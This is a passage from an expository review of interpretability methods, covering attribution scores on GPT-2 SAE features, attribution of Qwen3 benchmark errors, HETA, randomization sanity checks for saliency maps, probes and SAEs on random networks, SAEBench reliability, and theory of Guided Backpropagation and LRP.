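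Individual scores also predicted the size of effects better than averaged scores, but this advantage came from separating active features from inactive ones. Across all features, the correlation on the neural probe was 0.35 for individual scores and −0.22 for averaged scores. Many features with high average scores are inactive in any given sentence, and ablating an inactive feature does nothing. Among active features, the correlation was 0.08 for individual scores and 0.37 for averaged scores.

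### Adding a word and deleting one

A low correlation on ordinary sentences could mean that the attributions are wrong or that the experiment cannot detect correct ones. To distinguish between these possibilities, Xie and Al-Moubayed made pairs of sentences that differed in a known way. For deletions, they took sentences with exactly one word from a list of positive and negative words and removed that word. For insertions, they took sentences with no such word and added a clause of the form "it was wonderful." They used 100 pairs for each type of edit.

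GPT-2's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" moved in the expected direction in 77% of deletions and 70% of insertions, so the measurement worked, though not perfectly. The next test was whether the attributions ranked features whose activation had changed above those whose activation had not. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen changed feature ranks above a randomly chosen unchanged one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

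| Score | Inserted word | Deleted word |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, individual sentence | 0.792 | 0.520 |
| SHAP and gradient methods, averaged | 0.792 | 0.509 |
| Probe weight | 0.610 | 0.503 |

The scores identified the features affected by an insertion fairly well but barely identified those affected by a deletion. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, each of which changes too little to detect. They conclude that attributions identify the presence of an influence more reliably than its absence.

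Another, less interesting explanation is that the scores describe only the edited sentence, and a feature that was active because of "dreadful" may be inactive once the word is gone. SHAP compares the feature's activation with its average, which is usually also close to zero because SAE features are inactive most of the time. Using the original sentence as the baseline would provide information about the missing word, but Xie and Al-Moubayed avoided this because the scores would then be proportional to the changes they were meant to find.

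The edits also differ in position. The added clause puts the sentiment word at the end of the text, where the probe reads the features, while a deleted word may have been anywhere. A fairer comparison would insert and delete the same word in the same place.

The deletion results are still a useful warning to anyone who edits a prompt and expects the new attribution map to show what is missing. It is unknown how far the numbers carry over to other models, since they come from one layer of one small model, one SAE and one task, and some samples were tiny. In a first run with 20 randomly chosen features, SHAP's correlation with the size of steering effects on the neural probe was −0.30, compared with 0.21 for all 116 features. A correlation over 20 features has a very wide confidence interval.

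### Mistakes on ordinary benchmarks

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, tried to use attribution to debug real errors. They collected failures of small Qwen3 models on benchmarks for following instructions (IFEval), mathematics (MATH), programming (EvalPlus) and long tasks with software tools (GAIA2). In each failed answer, they looked for the first wrong token and for an alternative that would have put the answer back on course. They then attributed the difference

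Δℓ = logit(wrong token) − logit(right token)

to the words of the prompt and of the answer so far. A positive score means that a word favoured the mistake, and a negative score means that it favoured the correction. Their method, AttnLRP, starts from this difference and distributes it backwards through the network, layer by layer. In practice, the calculation is a modified form of gradient times input.

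In one example, a user asks for a Japan itinerary in Shakespearean style without commas. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, begins "In the land of thy golden halls" and adds a comma where "and" would have been acceptable. The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted against that comma, but its attribution score was not negative, whereas it was clearly negative in the model with 4 billion parameters. Tan and colleagues conclude that the small model gave the instruction too little weight.

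The finding here is that a score is missing. If the map is right, the instruction failed to restrain the model, and a good attribution method should show this, but the map alone is not enough to establish that it is right. Elsewhere, Tan and colleagues praise AttnLRP for giving "not allowed" and "commas" high importance in the same example. The two descriptions are consistent if those words had positive scores, meaning that mentioning commas made a comma more likely. One could test this by deleting the instruction and checking whether the comma became less likely.

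Across IFEval, MATH and EvalPlus, Tan and colleagues found no clue in the input attribution for 23 of 57 failures (40%). For each of the 23, they built an *attribution graph*, which traces how the scores pass between tokens from layer to layer. The graphs explained some of these failures but left a substantial share of those on MATH unexplained.

In one failure, a prompt told the model to repeat a request word for word and then suggest names in double angle brackets. After repeating the request, the model wrote "First", a word from the instructions, instead of opening the brackets. The input map showed strong scores for both options, so it did not reveal why the model chose the wrong one. In the graph, the score of the brackets jumped at layer 16, but "First" made large contributions at layers 18, 20 and 23 and finished with the higher score. The graph gives a more detailed account of the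 error than the input map, but Tan and colleagues did not test that account by changing those layers.

In one failure from MATH, the model correctly began the value of 1.0175²⁰ with 1.4 but wrote the next digit as 0 instead of 1. The prompt doesn't give this digit, so the model has to calculate it. An attribution map over the words can hardly show how the calculation went wrong, even if every score is correct.

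The 40% figure is less precise than it looks because it depends on two annotators' judgments of whether each map contained a clue. Before discussing their criteria, they agreed on only 47% to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark, though agreement later rose to 88% on a set of programming failures. More importantly, someone who already knows the right answer may see a convincing story in a wrong map or no obvious story in a correct one. "No clue" therefore measures how useful the maps were to these readers, not how often the method failed.

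The sample also favoured the method. Tan and colleagues found a suitable pair of tokens for only 17% to 41% of failures, depending on the benchmark, mainly because they often found no single replacement that corrected the answer. The sample therefore mostly excluded mistakes that build up over many steps.

They did test the highest scores by editing the text. On 60 failures, they masked tokens in order of their scores until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. With AttnLRP, this took 1.7 tokens on average and always succeeded, while with the plain gradient it took 3.7 and succeeded in 97% of cases. This is good evidence that AttnLRP ranks influential tokens better than the gradient does. It is weaker evidence that the scores explain the mistakes, because masking an important token can disrupt a prediction without producing the right one, and they did not compare the results with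 masking random tokens. The test also does not cover low scores, such as the one that the reading of the comma example depends on.

### Methods that agree better with interventions

The most positive results come from Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*. Their score for the influence of token i on the next token combines three quantities:

score(i) = Mᵢ · (β Sᵢ + γ Iᵢ)

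Mᵢ estimates how much information flows from token i to the position where the model makes its prediction, based on attention weights and the size of the vectors they apply to. Sᵢ uses second derivatives to measure how the model's sensitivity to the token changes, since a gradient can be zero even where a larger change to the token would affect the prediction. Iᵢ is the difference between the model's predictions with the token present and with it masked. The constants β and γ were both 0.5.

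Pramanik and colleagues tested the scores on 2,000 texts with activation patching. They replaced a token's contributions inside the network with those from a reference run and measured the drop in the log-probability of the correct next token. The table gives the rank correlation between each method's scores and these drops.

| Method | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters |
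|---|---|---|
| HETA | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| HETA without Mᵢ | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Attention rollout | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Gradient | 0.41 | 0.40 |

These correlations are far higher than those for GPT-2's SAE features, and even the plain gradient does better here than SHAP did on those features. This may be partly because the scores and the interventions both concern the model's next-token prediction, with no probe in between. The poor results on SAE features should therefore not be taken as typical of attribution in language models.

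HETA has an advantage in such tests because its masking term, Iᵢ, is measured by an intervention. This advantage matters most when the test also deletes tokens. It cannot explain the whole patching result, because the version without Mᵢ keeps the masking term and still scores much lower. The patching experiment did not compare HETA with masking alone, so it does not show what the second derivatives and the attention term add on this test.

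HETA's lead also depends heavily on how it is measured. On one benchmark with GPT-J, HETA scored 10.3 on a test that perturbs tokens according to their attribution scores, while no other method tested scored above 2.05. When tokens were deleted in order of importance on the same benchmark, HETA scored 0.60, an older method called GiLOT 0.59 and Integrated Gradients 0.52.

Another of the reported results is impossible as described. Pramanik and colleagues joined an irrelevant story to a passage containing the answer to a question, then subtracted the share of attribution on the story from the share on the relevant words. The shares add up to 1, so the difference cannot exceed 1, yet they report 4.25 to 5.10 for HETA. Either the formula or the numbers must be wrong. Until someone reproduces the experiments, this error is a reason to be cautious about the patching results too.

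Masking a word also raises the problem of what to put in its place, much as a grey patch does in a photograph. Shilpika and colleagues avoid an artificial gap by averaging over all the tokens that could have stood there. If p is the prompt, r the response and pᵢ the token in question, the score is

Aᵢ = log [ P(r | p) / P(r | p with pᵢ unknown) ]

The denominator is the average probability of the response over every possible token at position i, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each token given the rest of the prompt. A positive score means the actual token made the response more likely than a typical replacement would have.

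Researchers checked the attribution scores by replacing tokens with likely alternatives and generating new responses. Replacing tokens with scores far from zero, whether positive or negative, tended to produce more varied responses. In one prompt, a small Llama model gave a confused answer to a question about a text introduced by "Passage". The second half of that word had a negative score, and the model's probabilities favoured an ending that would fit "Sentence". When the researchers changed "Passage" to "Sentence", the model answered coherently that the year was 1997.

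The score identified a word worth changing, which is what someone debugging a prompt needs. But the comparison is a fairly easy test of the method, because the score is already based on the model's probabilities when words are replaced. The experiments also covered only seven prompts and eight models, none with more than 1.7 billion parameters.

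## Do explanations change when the network is randomized?

Experimenters can plant a feature to know what a network relies on, but this takes specially made data and a network trained on it. It is easier to destroy what an existing network has learned by replacing all its weights with random numbers. If a saliency map that outlines a bird stays the same afterward, it reflects nothing the network learned about birds. Experimenters can run this test on any photograph because they only compare two maps from the same method, and don't need to know what a correct map would look like.

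### Random weights

Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In *cascading randomization*, they replaced the weights of the output layer with random numbers, then those of the layer below as well, and so on down to the input. In a second version, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others as trained, to find out which layers each method responded to. After each randomization, they recomputed the maps and compared them with those from the trained network.

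"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomized Inception v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet dataset of photographs, in 17 stages. It also used small fully connected and convolutional networks trained on the MNIST digits and on Fashion MNIST, a set of pictures of clothing.

They measured the similarity of two maps in four ways. Two were rank correlations, one with signs and one without, which compare the order in which the maps rank the pixels. The version without signs treats strong evidence for a class and strong evidence against it as equally important. The other two were SSIM and a correlation between the edge directions in the maps. As a check, they compared real maps from 50 photographs with random noise, and every measure averaged within 0.005 of zero.

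The gradient and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed as the weights were randomized. Guided Backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map to add fine detail. Their maps hardly changed on any network or dataset, even after all the weights were randomized. Randomizing single layers gave the same result. Adebayo and colleagues tested a network trained to estimate children's ages from hand X-rays, and its Guided Backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the one they got after randomizing all of its weights.

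Whether Grad-CAM passes the randomization test depends somewhat on how similarity is measured. By the structural similarity index (SSIM), its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals after randomization as those of the two methods that failed, perhaps because coarse, smooth maps tend to resemble one another.

With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the outline of the bird was still visible after several stages of randomization, and the unsigned rank correlation stayed high. The signed correlation, however, fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The maps still highlighted the same pixels, but whether a pixel counted for or against the class was now random.

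The investment model from the first section behaves the same way. If its two weights are random numbers between −10 and 10, with $100,000 still in the first investment and $1,000 in the second, gradient times input gives the first investment the score with the larger magnitude about 99.5% of the time, but the sign is random. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied an image by random numbers in place of the gradient, and the image's structure still dominated the result. This is especially true of MNIST digits, because their background pixels are zero and remain zero after multiplication.

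Many published saliency maps show only the size of each score, which is the part that persisted after the network was randomized. A reader looking at such a map from Integrated Gradients could easily mistake a randomized network for a trained one.

### Shuffled labels

A network with random weights cannot do anything useful, so Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, where a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7. They trained each network until it gave the assigned label for more than 95% of the training images. It could do this only by memorising them, and it did no better than guessing on new images. They then compared its attribution maps for test images with those of a network trained on the true labels.

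The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more fragmented. The Integrated Gradients and gradient times input maps again changed mainly in sign, and the digit was still clearly visible. The Guided Backpropagation map changed this time, but it still showed most of the digit as positive evidence. Someone who saw only that map would probably find it reasonable, although the network had learned nothing general about digits.

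### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness, using no classifier and no training. Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looked strikingly similar to some saliency maps, especially those from Guided Backpropagation and its variants, the same methods whose maps hardly changed when the network was randomized. A saliency map that traces a bird's outline therefore does not by itself show that the network recognised the bird, because an edge detector would trace the same outline.

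They also worked out why edges appear in the maps of a very simple convolutional network. The network slides one 3 × 3 filter w over the image x, passes each result through a ReLU, and adds everything up to get the output l. Away from the border, the gradient for the pixel in row i and column j is

∂l/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₘ a₍ᵢ₊ₖ, ⱼ₊ₘ₎ wₖₘ, with k and m running from −1 to 1

where a is 1 at positions where the ReLU passes the signal on and 0 where it blocks it. In an even patch of sky, all the nearby values of a are the same, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At the edge of a wing the pattern of ones and zeros changes, and the gradient changes with it. This happens with almost any filter, including a random one.

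However, the formula describes the plain gradient, which passed the test. Changing the weights w changes the gradient's values, even if the edges remain visible. A map that shows edges may therefore still depend on the network, and checking this requires comparing the maps before and after randomization.

### The same methods on other networks

Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, repeated the weight test on three networks that locate and name the objects in a photograph. They tested Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and a SmoothGrad version of each. They examined 15 detections by eye and scored how much the maps changed, with higher scores for larger changes. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, both versions of Integrated Gradients scored 5, but both versions of Guided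 Backpropagation scored only 1.

Guided Backpropagation did well on EfficientDet-D0 because it differs from the plain gradient only in how it treats ReLUs, and this network has none. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the result depends more on the network than on the attribution method. Fifteen detections scored by eye are weak evidence for ranking networks, but they are enough to show that a method can pass on one network and fail on another.

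SSIM was also misleading for Faster R-CNN. When the network's weights were random, its Guided Backpropagation maps were covered in a checkerboard pattern. This pattern gave them fairly high SSIM scores against the original maps, even though it had shifted.

### Probes and the dead salmon

Researchers can also run an interpretability method on the activations of a randomized network. Suppose a probe, a small classifier trained on activations, can predict from layer 8 of a language model whether a film review is positive. If a probe does as well on a network with random weights, the first probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model has computed the sentiment by layer 8.

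*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a well-known neuroscience demonstration. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what the people were feeling. They then tested each voxel, a small cube of the scanned tissue, for a difference in signal between the photographs and rest. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed the usual threshold of p < 0.001, several of them in a cluster inside the brain cavity.

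With that threshold and that many tests, about eight voxels should pass by chance. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no voxels remained, even at much looser thresholds. The mistake was common. In the journal version, they counted 260 relevant studies published in *NeuroImage* in 2008, of which 67 reported results without such a correction.

The AI counterpart to the salmon study used BERT, a language model from 2018, with random weights. The experimenters fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. They then tested whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlated with sentiment. Some correlations were significant at p < 0.05 without correction for multiple tests, which the experimenters deliberately left out. As with the salmon, correction would probably remove these findings. The experimenters also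 trained a probe on each layer, and it predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests would not remove this result, because the probe really can predict sentiment.

A probe can learn to classify sentiment from a BERT with random weights because the network still gives each word its own vector, and the random layers mix these vectors without erasing all the differences. The average over a sentence therefore keeps a rough record of which words were in it, and the probe, rather than BERT, can learn from the labels that "awful" goes with bad reviews.

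To measure what training adds, one can compare the trained network with a *computational null*, a version known to lack the claimed mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three such comparisons, each with 100 randomized networks:

| What the probe predicts | Network | Randomized part | Result for the trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a film review | BERT | All weights | Far better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer significantly better than the random networks |
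| Part of speech of each word | BERT | All weights | Significantly better than the random networks only in the middle layers |
| Latitude and longitude of a named place | Pythia, 160 million parameters | Everything between the word embeddings and the output | Clearly better in the final layers |

The sentiment result is the most striking, but it does not show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. The probes used only 1,000 sentences, and the gap between the trained and random networks grew towards the later layers. A larger sample might well have made the gap significant.

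For the place names, the experimenters kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the network's first layer. A probe on these alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the trained layers did somewhat better than the random ones. The final layers of the trained model beat the null by about 25 standard deviations, so the model did learn something about geography in those layers. But most of the information the probe used there was already in the embeddings. If the experimenters had compared the probe only with guessing, as is usual, all of that information would have seemed to come from the layers.

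### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Unlike a probe, which looks for something the experimenter has chosen, an SAE finds its features without labels. Researchers often judge an SAE by whether its features have recognisable meanings, and they usually automate the judgment. One language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a description, and another uses the description to predict where the feature will be active. The feature counts as interpretable if the predictions are good.

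Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions of it. The first replaced every weight with a random number, keeping the average and spread of each weight matrix. The second kept the trained word vectors at the input and output and randomized the rest. The third was the model before its first training step.

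They also included a control that they expected to score poorly, in which the trained model received new noise in place of a token's vector each time the token occurred. Interpretability scores for this control were close to chance, which shows that the measure can give a low score when there is nothing to describe.

For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower, consistent with an earlier study that found a clear difference in one-layer transformers. The trained and random models also tended to be closer to each other than to the control on measures of how well the SAE reconstructed the activations.

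Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In random models, features tended to respond to only one or a few tokens. In the trained model, the spread increased from layer to layer, which is expected if later features represent more abstract things. A feature that is active only on the word "serendipitous" earns a high score because it is easy to describe and predict, even though a simple lookup table could reproduce it.

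The scoring method therefore correctly rates the features of a random network as interpretable, but a feature's interpretability is not evidence that the network learned it.

Why would a random network have such features at all? Heap and colleagues consider two explanations. One is that text is already sparse, since any passage contains only a few of the possible words, and that random layers preserve this. If an activation x is a sparse set of causes z mixed by a matrix D, plus noise, then multiplying by random weights W gives

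Wx = (WD)z + W · noise

which is again a sparse set of causes, mixed by a different matrix. The other explanation is that random layers make activations sparser than their input. Small experiments gave some support to both, and the question remains open.

In chess, by contrast, an earlier study found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because a concept in language often coincides with a rare word, whereas a chess concept such as a knight fork need not appear so rarely on the board. If so, the random-network results mainly cast doubt on whether features that closely track the input reflect what the model learned. Heap and colleagues allow that SAEs may find more in trained models, but argue that average interpretability scores cannot establish this.

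### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

The random numbers can also go into the SAE instead of the model. An SAE has two halves. The encoder decides which features are active and how strongly, and the decoder gives each feature a direction, then adds the active directions up to rebuild the activation:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on a real model while keeping either the encoder or the decoder at or near its random starting values. With a *frozen decoder*, the feature directions stayed fixed. With a *soft-frozen decoder*, each direction could change as long as its cosine similarity to its starting direction stayed at or above 0.8. With a *frozen encoder*, the patterns that activate each feature stayed random, and training changed only the activation thresholds and the decoder.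 Most of the results come from the middle of Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, and from SAEs with 73,728 features.

The soft-frozen decoder came close to a fully trained SAE, scoring 0.79 against 0.85 for reconstruction and 0.88 against 0.90 for automated interpretability. RAVEL tests whether editing a few features can change the model's output to place Paris in Japan, for example, while still giving French as the language spoken in Paris. On this test, the soft-frozen decoder reached 0.78, while the fully trained SAE scored between 0.72 and 0.74 at most settings.

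Stricter baselines did worse. A completely frozen decoder scored only 0.58 for reconstruction and 0.57 to 0.62 for editing, and a frozen encoder scored 0.60 and 0.63. Yet both did well on a test of how accurately the single best feature identifies a concept, such as the language of a text. In one comparison, the fully trained SAE and the frozen decoder both scored 0.70 and the frozen encoder scored 0.65, where guessing gives 0.50. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

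Korznikov and colleagues rightly conclude that the usual scores are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features, but the near-tie with the soft-frozen decoder is weaker evidence than it looks. The activations have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in such a space typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.02. A decoder direction that must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with an unrelated target. The decoder could therefore still learn a lot, and the encoder had no such limit. The frozen encoder is a better test of whether activation patterns have to be learned, and it did worse on every measure.

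The results of a separate experiment are harder to dismiss because the true features were known. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations with 100 dimensions from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of them active at a time. They gave each SAE the right number of features and the right number of active ones. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, four types of SAE all accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost exclusively the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, and it recovered 99.9% when all directions were equally common.

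This is a failure result because the correct features were known and most of the SAEs missed most of them. It also shows that an SAE can reconstruct its input well without finding the right features. The artificial features were active independently of one another, unlike those of a language model, so the percentages may not carry over to language models.

### Benchmarks that miss a scrambled decoder

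If random parts can score so well, the benchmarks need testing too. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examines six tests from SAEBench, the standard collection for comparing SAEs. One check used a published SAE for Gemma 2 and two damaged versions of it. In the first, Chanin shuffled the rows of the decoder, so each feature was still active at the right times but pointed in another feature's direction. In the second, he replaced the weights with random ones and adjusted the threshold to keep about as many features active as before, roughly 125 at a time.

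| Test | What it measures | Original | Scrambled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Whether a few features identify a concept | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes | The same, on many more datasets | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Autointerp | Whether descriptions predict when features are active | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | Whether edits change one fact and spare others | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
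| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether deleting features removes a bias from a probe | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether deleting features harms one probe and spares others | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Sparse probing, sae-probes and autointerp did not detect the scrambled decoder at all, because they measure only when features are active and ignore their directions. This may not matter to someone who uses an SAE only to detect a concept. But editing a model by adding or removing a feature depends on the feature's direction, and an SAE could score perfectly on these three tests with every direction wrong. This also helps explain why the frozen decoder of Korznikov and colleagues did so well at probing, since the test measured only the encoder, which had been trained.

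The SAE with random weights scored lower than the original on all six tests, but it still scored about 0.74 on the two probing tests. On sparse probing it scored 0.744, even though it is a random projection that has learned nothing. Compared only with the 0.5 expected from guessing, that score could be mistaken for that of a weak but useful SAE. The original SAE beats guessing by 0.358 on this test, and random weights provide 0.244 of that. Only the remaining 0.114, about a third, can count as evidence for what the SAE learned.

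The tests that detected the scrambling also have problems. The TPP score fell from 0.046 to 0.004, but the original score varied by 0.029 from run to run, so the drop is not convincing. TPP and SCR also failed other checks. In some settings, both scores fell as an SAE was trained for longer. On artificial data with known features, SCR rated a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 imperfect ones, and the standard TPP score did not correlate with how well an SAE recovered the true directions. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both. He considers sae-probes the most reliable of the six, even though it cannot detect a scrambled decoder.

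RAVEL clearly detected the scrambling, and its main score hardly varied between runs. Chanin could not test it on the artificial data because it needs a real language model to edit. An SAE with a random encoder and a trained decoder scored 0.63, far above the 0.29 for an SAE with random weights throughout. The trained decoder probably adapts to the random encoder, so the features can still be used for editing. If so, a high RAVEL score is good evidence that the encoder and decoder fit together, but not that the model itself uses the same features.

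## Does a failed randomization test mean that the method ignores the network?

If a map looks the same after randomization, the method may be unable to respond to the weights. But the randomized network may still do part of what the trained one did, or the similarity measure may have failed to detect a real change. For some methods, including Guided Backpropagation, a proof shows that the method is at least partly the cause.

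### How Guided Backpropagation copies the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, analysed a small convolutional network with random weights. The network applies a set of filters to every small patch of the image, passes the results through ReLUs, and takes a weighted sum to get each class score. They proved that with enough filters, the Guided Backpropagation map is approximately the input image, whichever class is being explained.

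For a single patch, the backward calculation gives

Σᵢ h(vᵢ) wᵢ, summed over the filters with wᵢ · y > 0

where h(v) = v for the gradient and h(v) = max(v, 0) for Guided Backpropagation. The ReLUs have already removed every filter that points away from the patch. The remaining filters point in random directions on the patch's side, so their sideways parts cancel and their average points along y. The gradient multiplies each filter by a random v that is as often negative as positive, so everything averages out to noise. Guided Backpropagation drops the negative values of v, and the sum approaches

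N · (c² / 2π) · y / ‖y‖

where c is the standard deviation of the weights. Putting the patches back in their places gives a picture of the input. (The division by ‖y‖ makes dim patches as strong as bright ones, so the copy is not exact.)

The small size of the filters matters. With fully connected layers, even 70,000 hidden units gave a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

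In a trained network, the recovery is only partial. The early filters respond mostly to edges, so flat patches drop out, which explains the resemblance to an edge detector. Nie and colleagues also found that in VGG-16, the backward signals from different units of the first fully connected layer are nearly the same, so it hardly matters how later layers combine them. When they kept the trained convolutional layers and randomized the fully connected ones, the map stayed almost the same. When they randomized only the first convolutional layer, it became blurry. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a fur hat. This changed the gradient map greatly but hardly affected the Guided Backpropagation map.

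So Guided Backpropagation does respond to some weights, mainly those of the early layers, which all classes share. This fits a later correction to the original experiment. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) confirmed a bug in the code of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that kept the Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps from changing when randomization reached the early layers. The published maps therefore exaggerated the insensitivity to early layers, though the insensitivity to later layers is real.

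### How some rules forget the later layers

*Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (LRP) starts with the class score and passes it back through the network, with each unit dividing its share among its inputs. Several methods use a version called the z⁺-rule, which counts only positive contributions. Unit j passes the following fraction of its share to input i:

[wᵢⱼ aᵢ]⁺ / Σₖ [wₖⱼ aₖ]⁺

where aᵢ is the activation of input i, wᵢⱼ is the weight between the two, and [ ]⁺ turns negative numbers into zero. The fractions for one layer form a matrix with no negative entries, and the map is the product of all these matrices applied to a starting vector that selects the class.

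Sixt and colleagues proved that such a product approaches a matrix of rank one as the number of layers grows. The theorem requires the matrices to settle towards a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. A rank-one matrix has the form C = cγᵀ, so for any vector v,

Cv = (γᵀv) c

The result is the same vector c multiplied by a number, whatever v the later layers supply. After the map is scaled for display, the later layers can at most flip its sign.

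A network with two pixels and two units in every layer shows how this happens. Suppose the matrix is the same at each layer:

A = [ 0.8  0.4 ; 0.2  0.6 ]

The "cat" score starts entirely at the first unit of the top layer, and the "dog" score starts entirely at the second. The table shows how each score is divided between the two units, and finally between the two pixels.

| Layers passed | "Cat" | "Dog" |
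|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% and 20% | 40% and 60% |
| 2 | 72% and 28% | 56% and 44% |
| 3 | 68.8% and 31.2% | 62.4% and 37.6% |
| 6 | 66.8% and 33.2% | 66.4% and 33.6% |

Each layer mixes the two columns of the previous product, so the new columns lie between the old ones. Here each layer shrinks the gap to 0.4 times its previous size. Negative entries can prevent this convergence. If the 0.4 in A becomes −0.4, the two results still point about 103° apart after six layers. The gradient's matrices contain negative weights, and Sixt and colleagues found that the gradient does not converge.

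Real networks have a limited number of layers, each with a different matrix, but convergence can still be fast. In a simulation with random non-negative matrices shaped like the layers of VGG-16, the columns became identical to within rounding error after seven multiplications. Sixt and colleagues also tested real networks by sending pairs of random vectors backwards from the final layer and measuring how closely the results aligned. Almost all the modified rules reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. On VGG-16, the z⁺-rule produced almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" from the same photograph.

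PatternAttribution, which had passed the input-shift test of Kindermans and colleagues, also converged, although the theorem does not cover it. The two exceptions were a form of LRP that is equivalent to gradient times input in ReLU networks, and DeepLIFT, which compares each activation with its value on a reference input. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative contributions mix. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged like the others, which is good evidence that the mixing had prevented convergence.

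*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) proposes one explanation for both Guided Backpropagation and the z⁺-rule. Both methods delete parts of the backward signal, which brings it closer to the layer's activations and so, layer by layer, closer to the input. Random weights do not disturb this process if they point equally in all directions. When Zheng and colleagues set most of the weights in the upper layers to zero instead of randomizing them, the maps lost much of their content.

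They see this as evidence against the rank-one explanation, which they take to imply that no change to the upper layers can matter. But deleting so many weights could easily produce the zero or orthogonal columns that the theorem excludes, so both explanations could be right.

### Black pixels and discarded signs

Gradient times input does use all the weights, but on a sparse image its maps can suggest otherwise. Suppose a drawing has 80 black pixels with value 0 and 20 white pixels with value 1, and two unrelated networks have gradients drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero. Every black pixel scores zero in both maps. The correlation between the maps is about 0.58 if they show only the size of each score, but zero if they keep the signs.

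With a black baseline, black pixels correctly receive zero attribution whatever the network's weights are, because they do not differ from the baseline. Agreement on these pixels is therefore not evidence of whether the method uses the network.

According to *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022), Sundararajan and Taly objected in a 2018 note that Integrated Gradients had failed the original test only because the signs of its attributions were discarded.

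### What survives when the top layers are random

Binder and colleagues also object to the randomization itself. For most of the cascading test, the lower layers still have their trained weights, and the network has the form

f(x) = g(φ(x))

where φ is the trained part and g the randomized part. If φ does not respond to a pixel, f cannot respond to it either, whatever g does. A faithful method must give that pixel a score near zero both before and after randomization. When Binder and colleagues randomized VGG-16 from layer 12 upwards, LRP continued to treat the surface of a lake and an area of grass as irrelevant.

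Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose a randomized unit receives two equally large groups of activations, and every activation in one group is at least K times as large as any in the other. Binder and colleagues derive a bound on the chance that the weaker group contributes more than the stronger one, given that the stronger one's contribution is positive:

P = 1/2 − arctan(K) / π

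For K = 10, this chance is about 3%. If there are nine times as many weak activations as strong ones, K must be divided by √9 = 3, which raises the chance to about 9%. So an object that strongly activates the last trained layer will probably still affect the output, though perhaps in favour of a different class.

*Skip connections*, which copy a layer's input and add it to the layer's output, preserve even more. If one randomizes a layer that has a skip connection around it, the network behaves approximately like

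A(x; θ) + B(x)

where only A depends on the random weights θ. Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of ResNet-34, and the scores for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original scores. The LRP maps hardly changed either. That is the right result for a faithful method, because the network's behaviour had not changed much.

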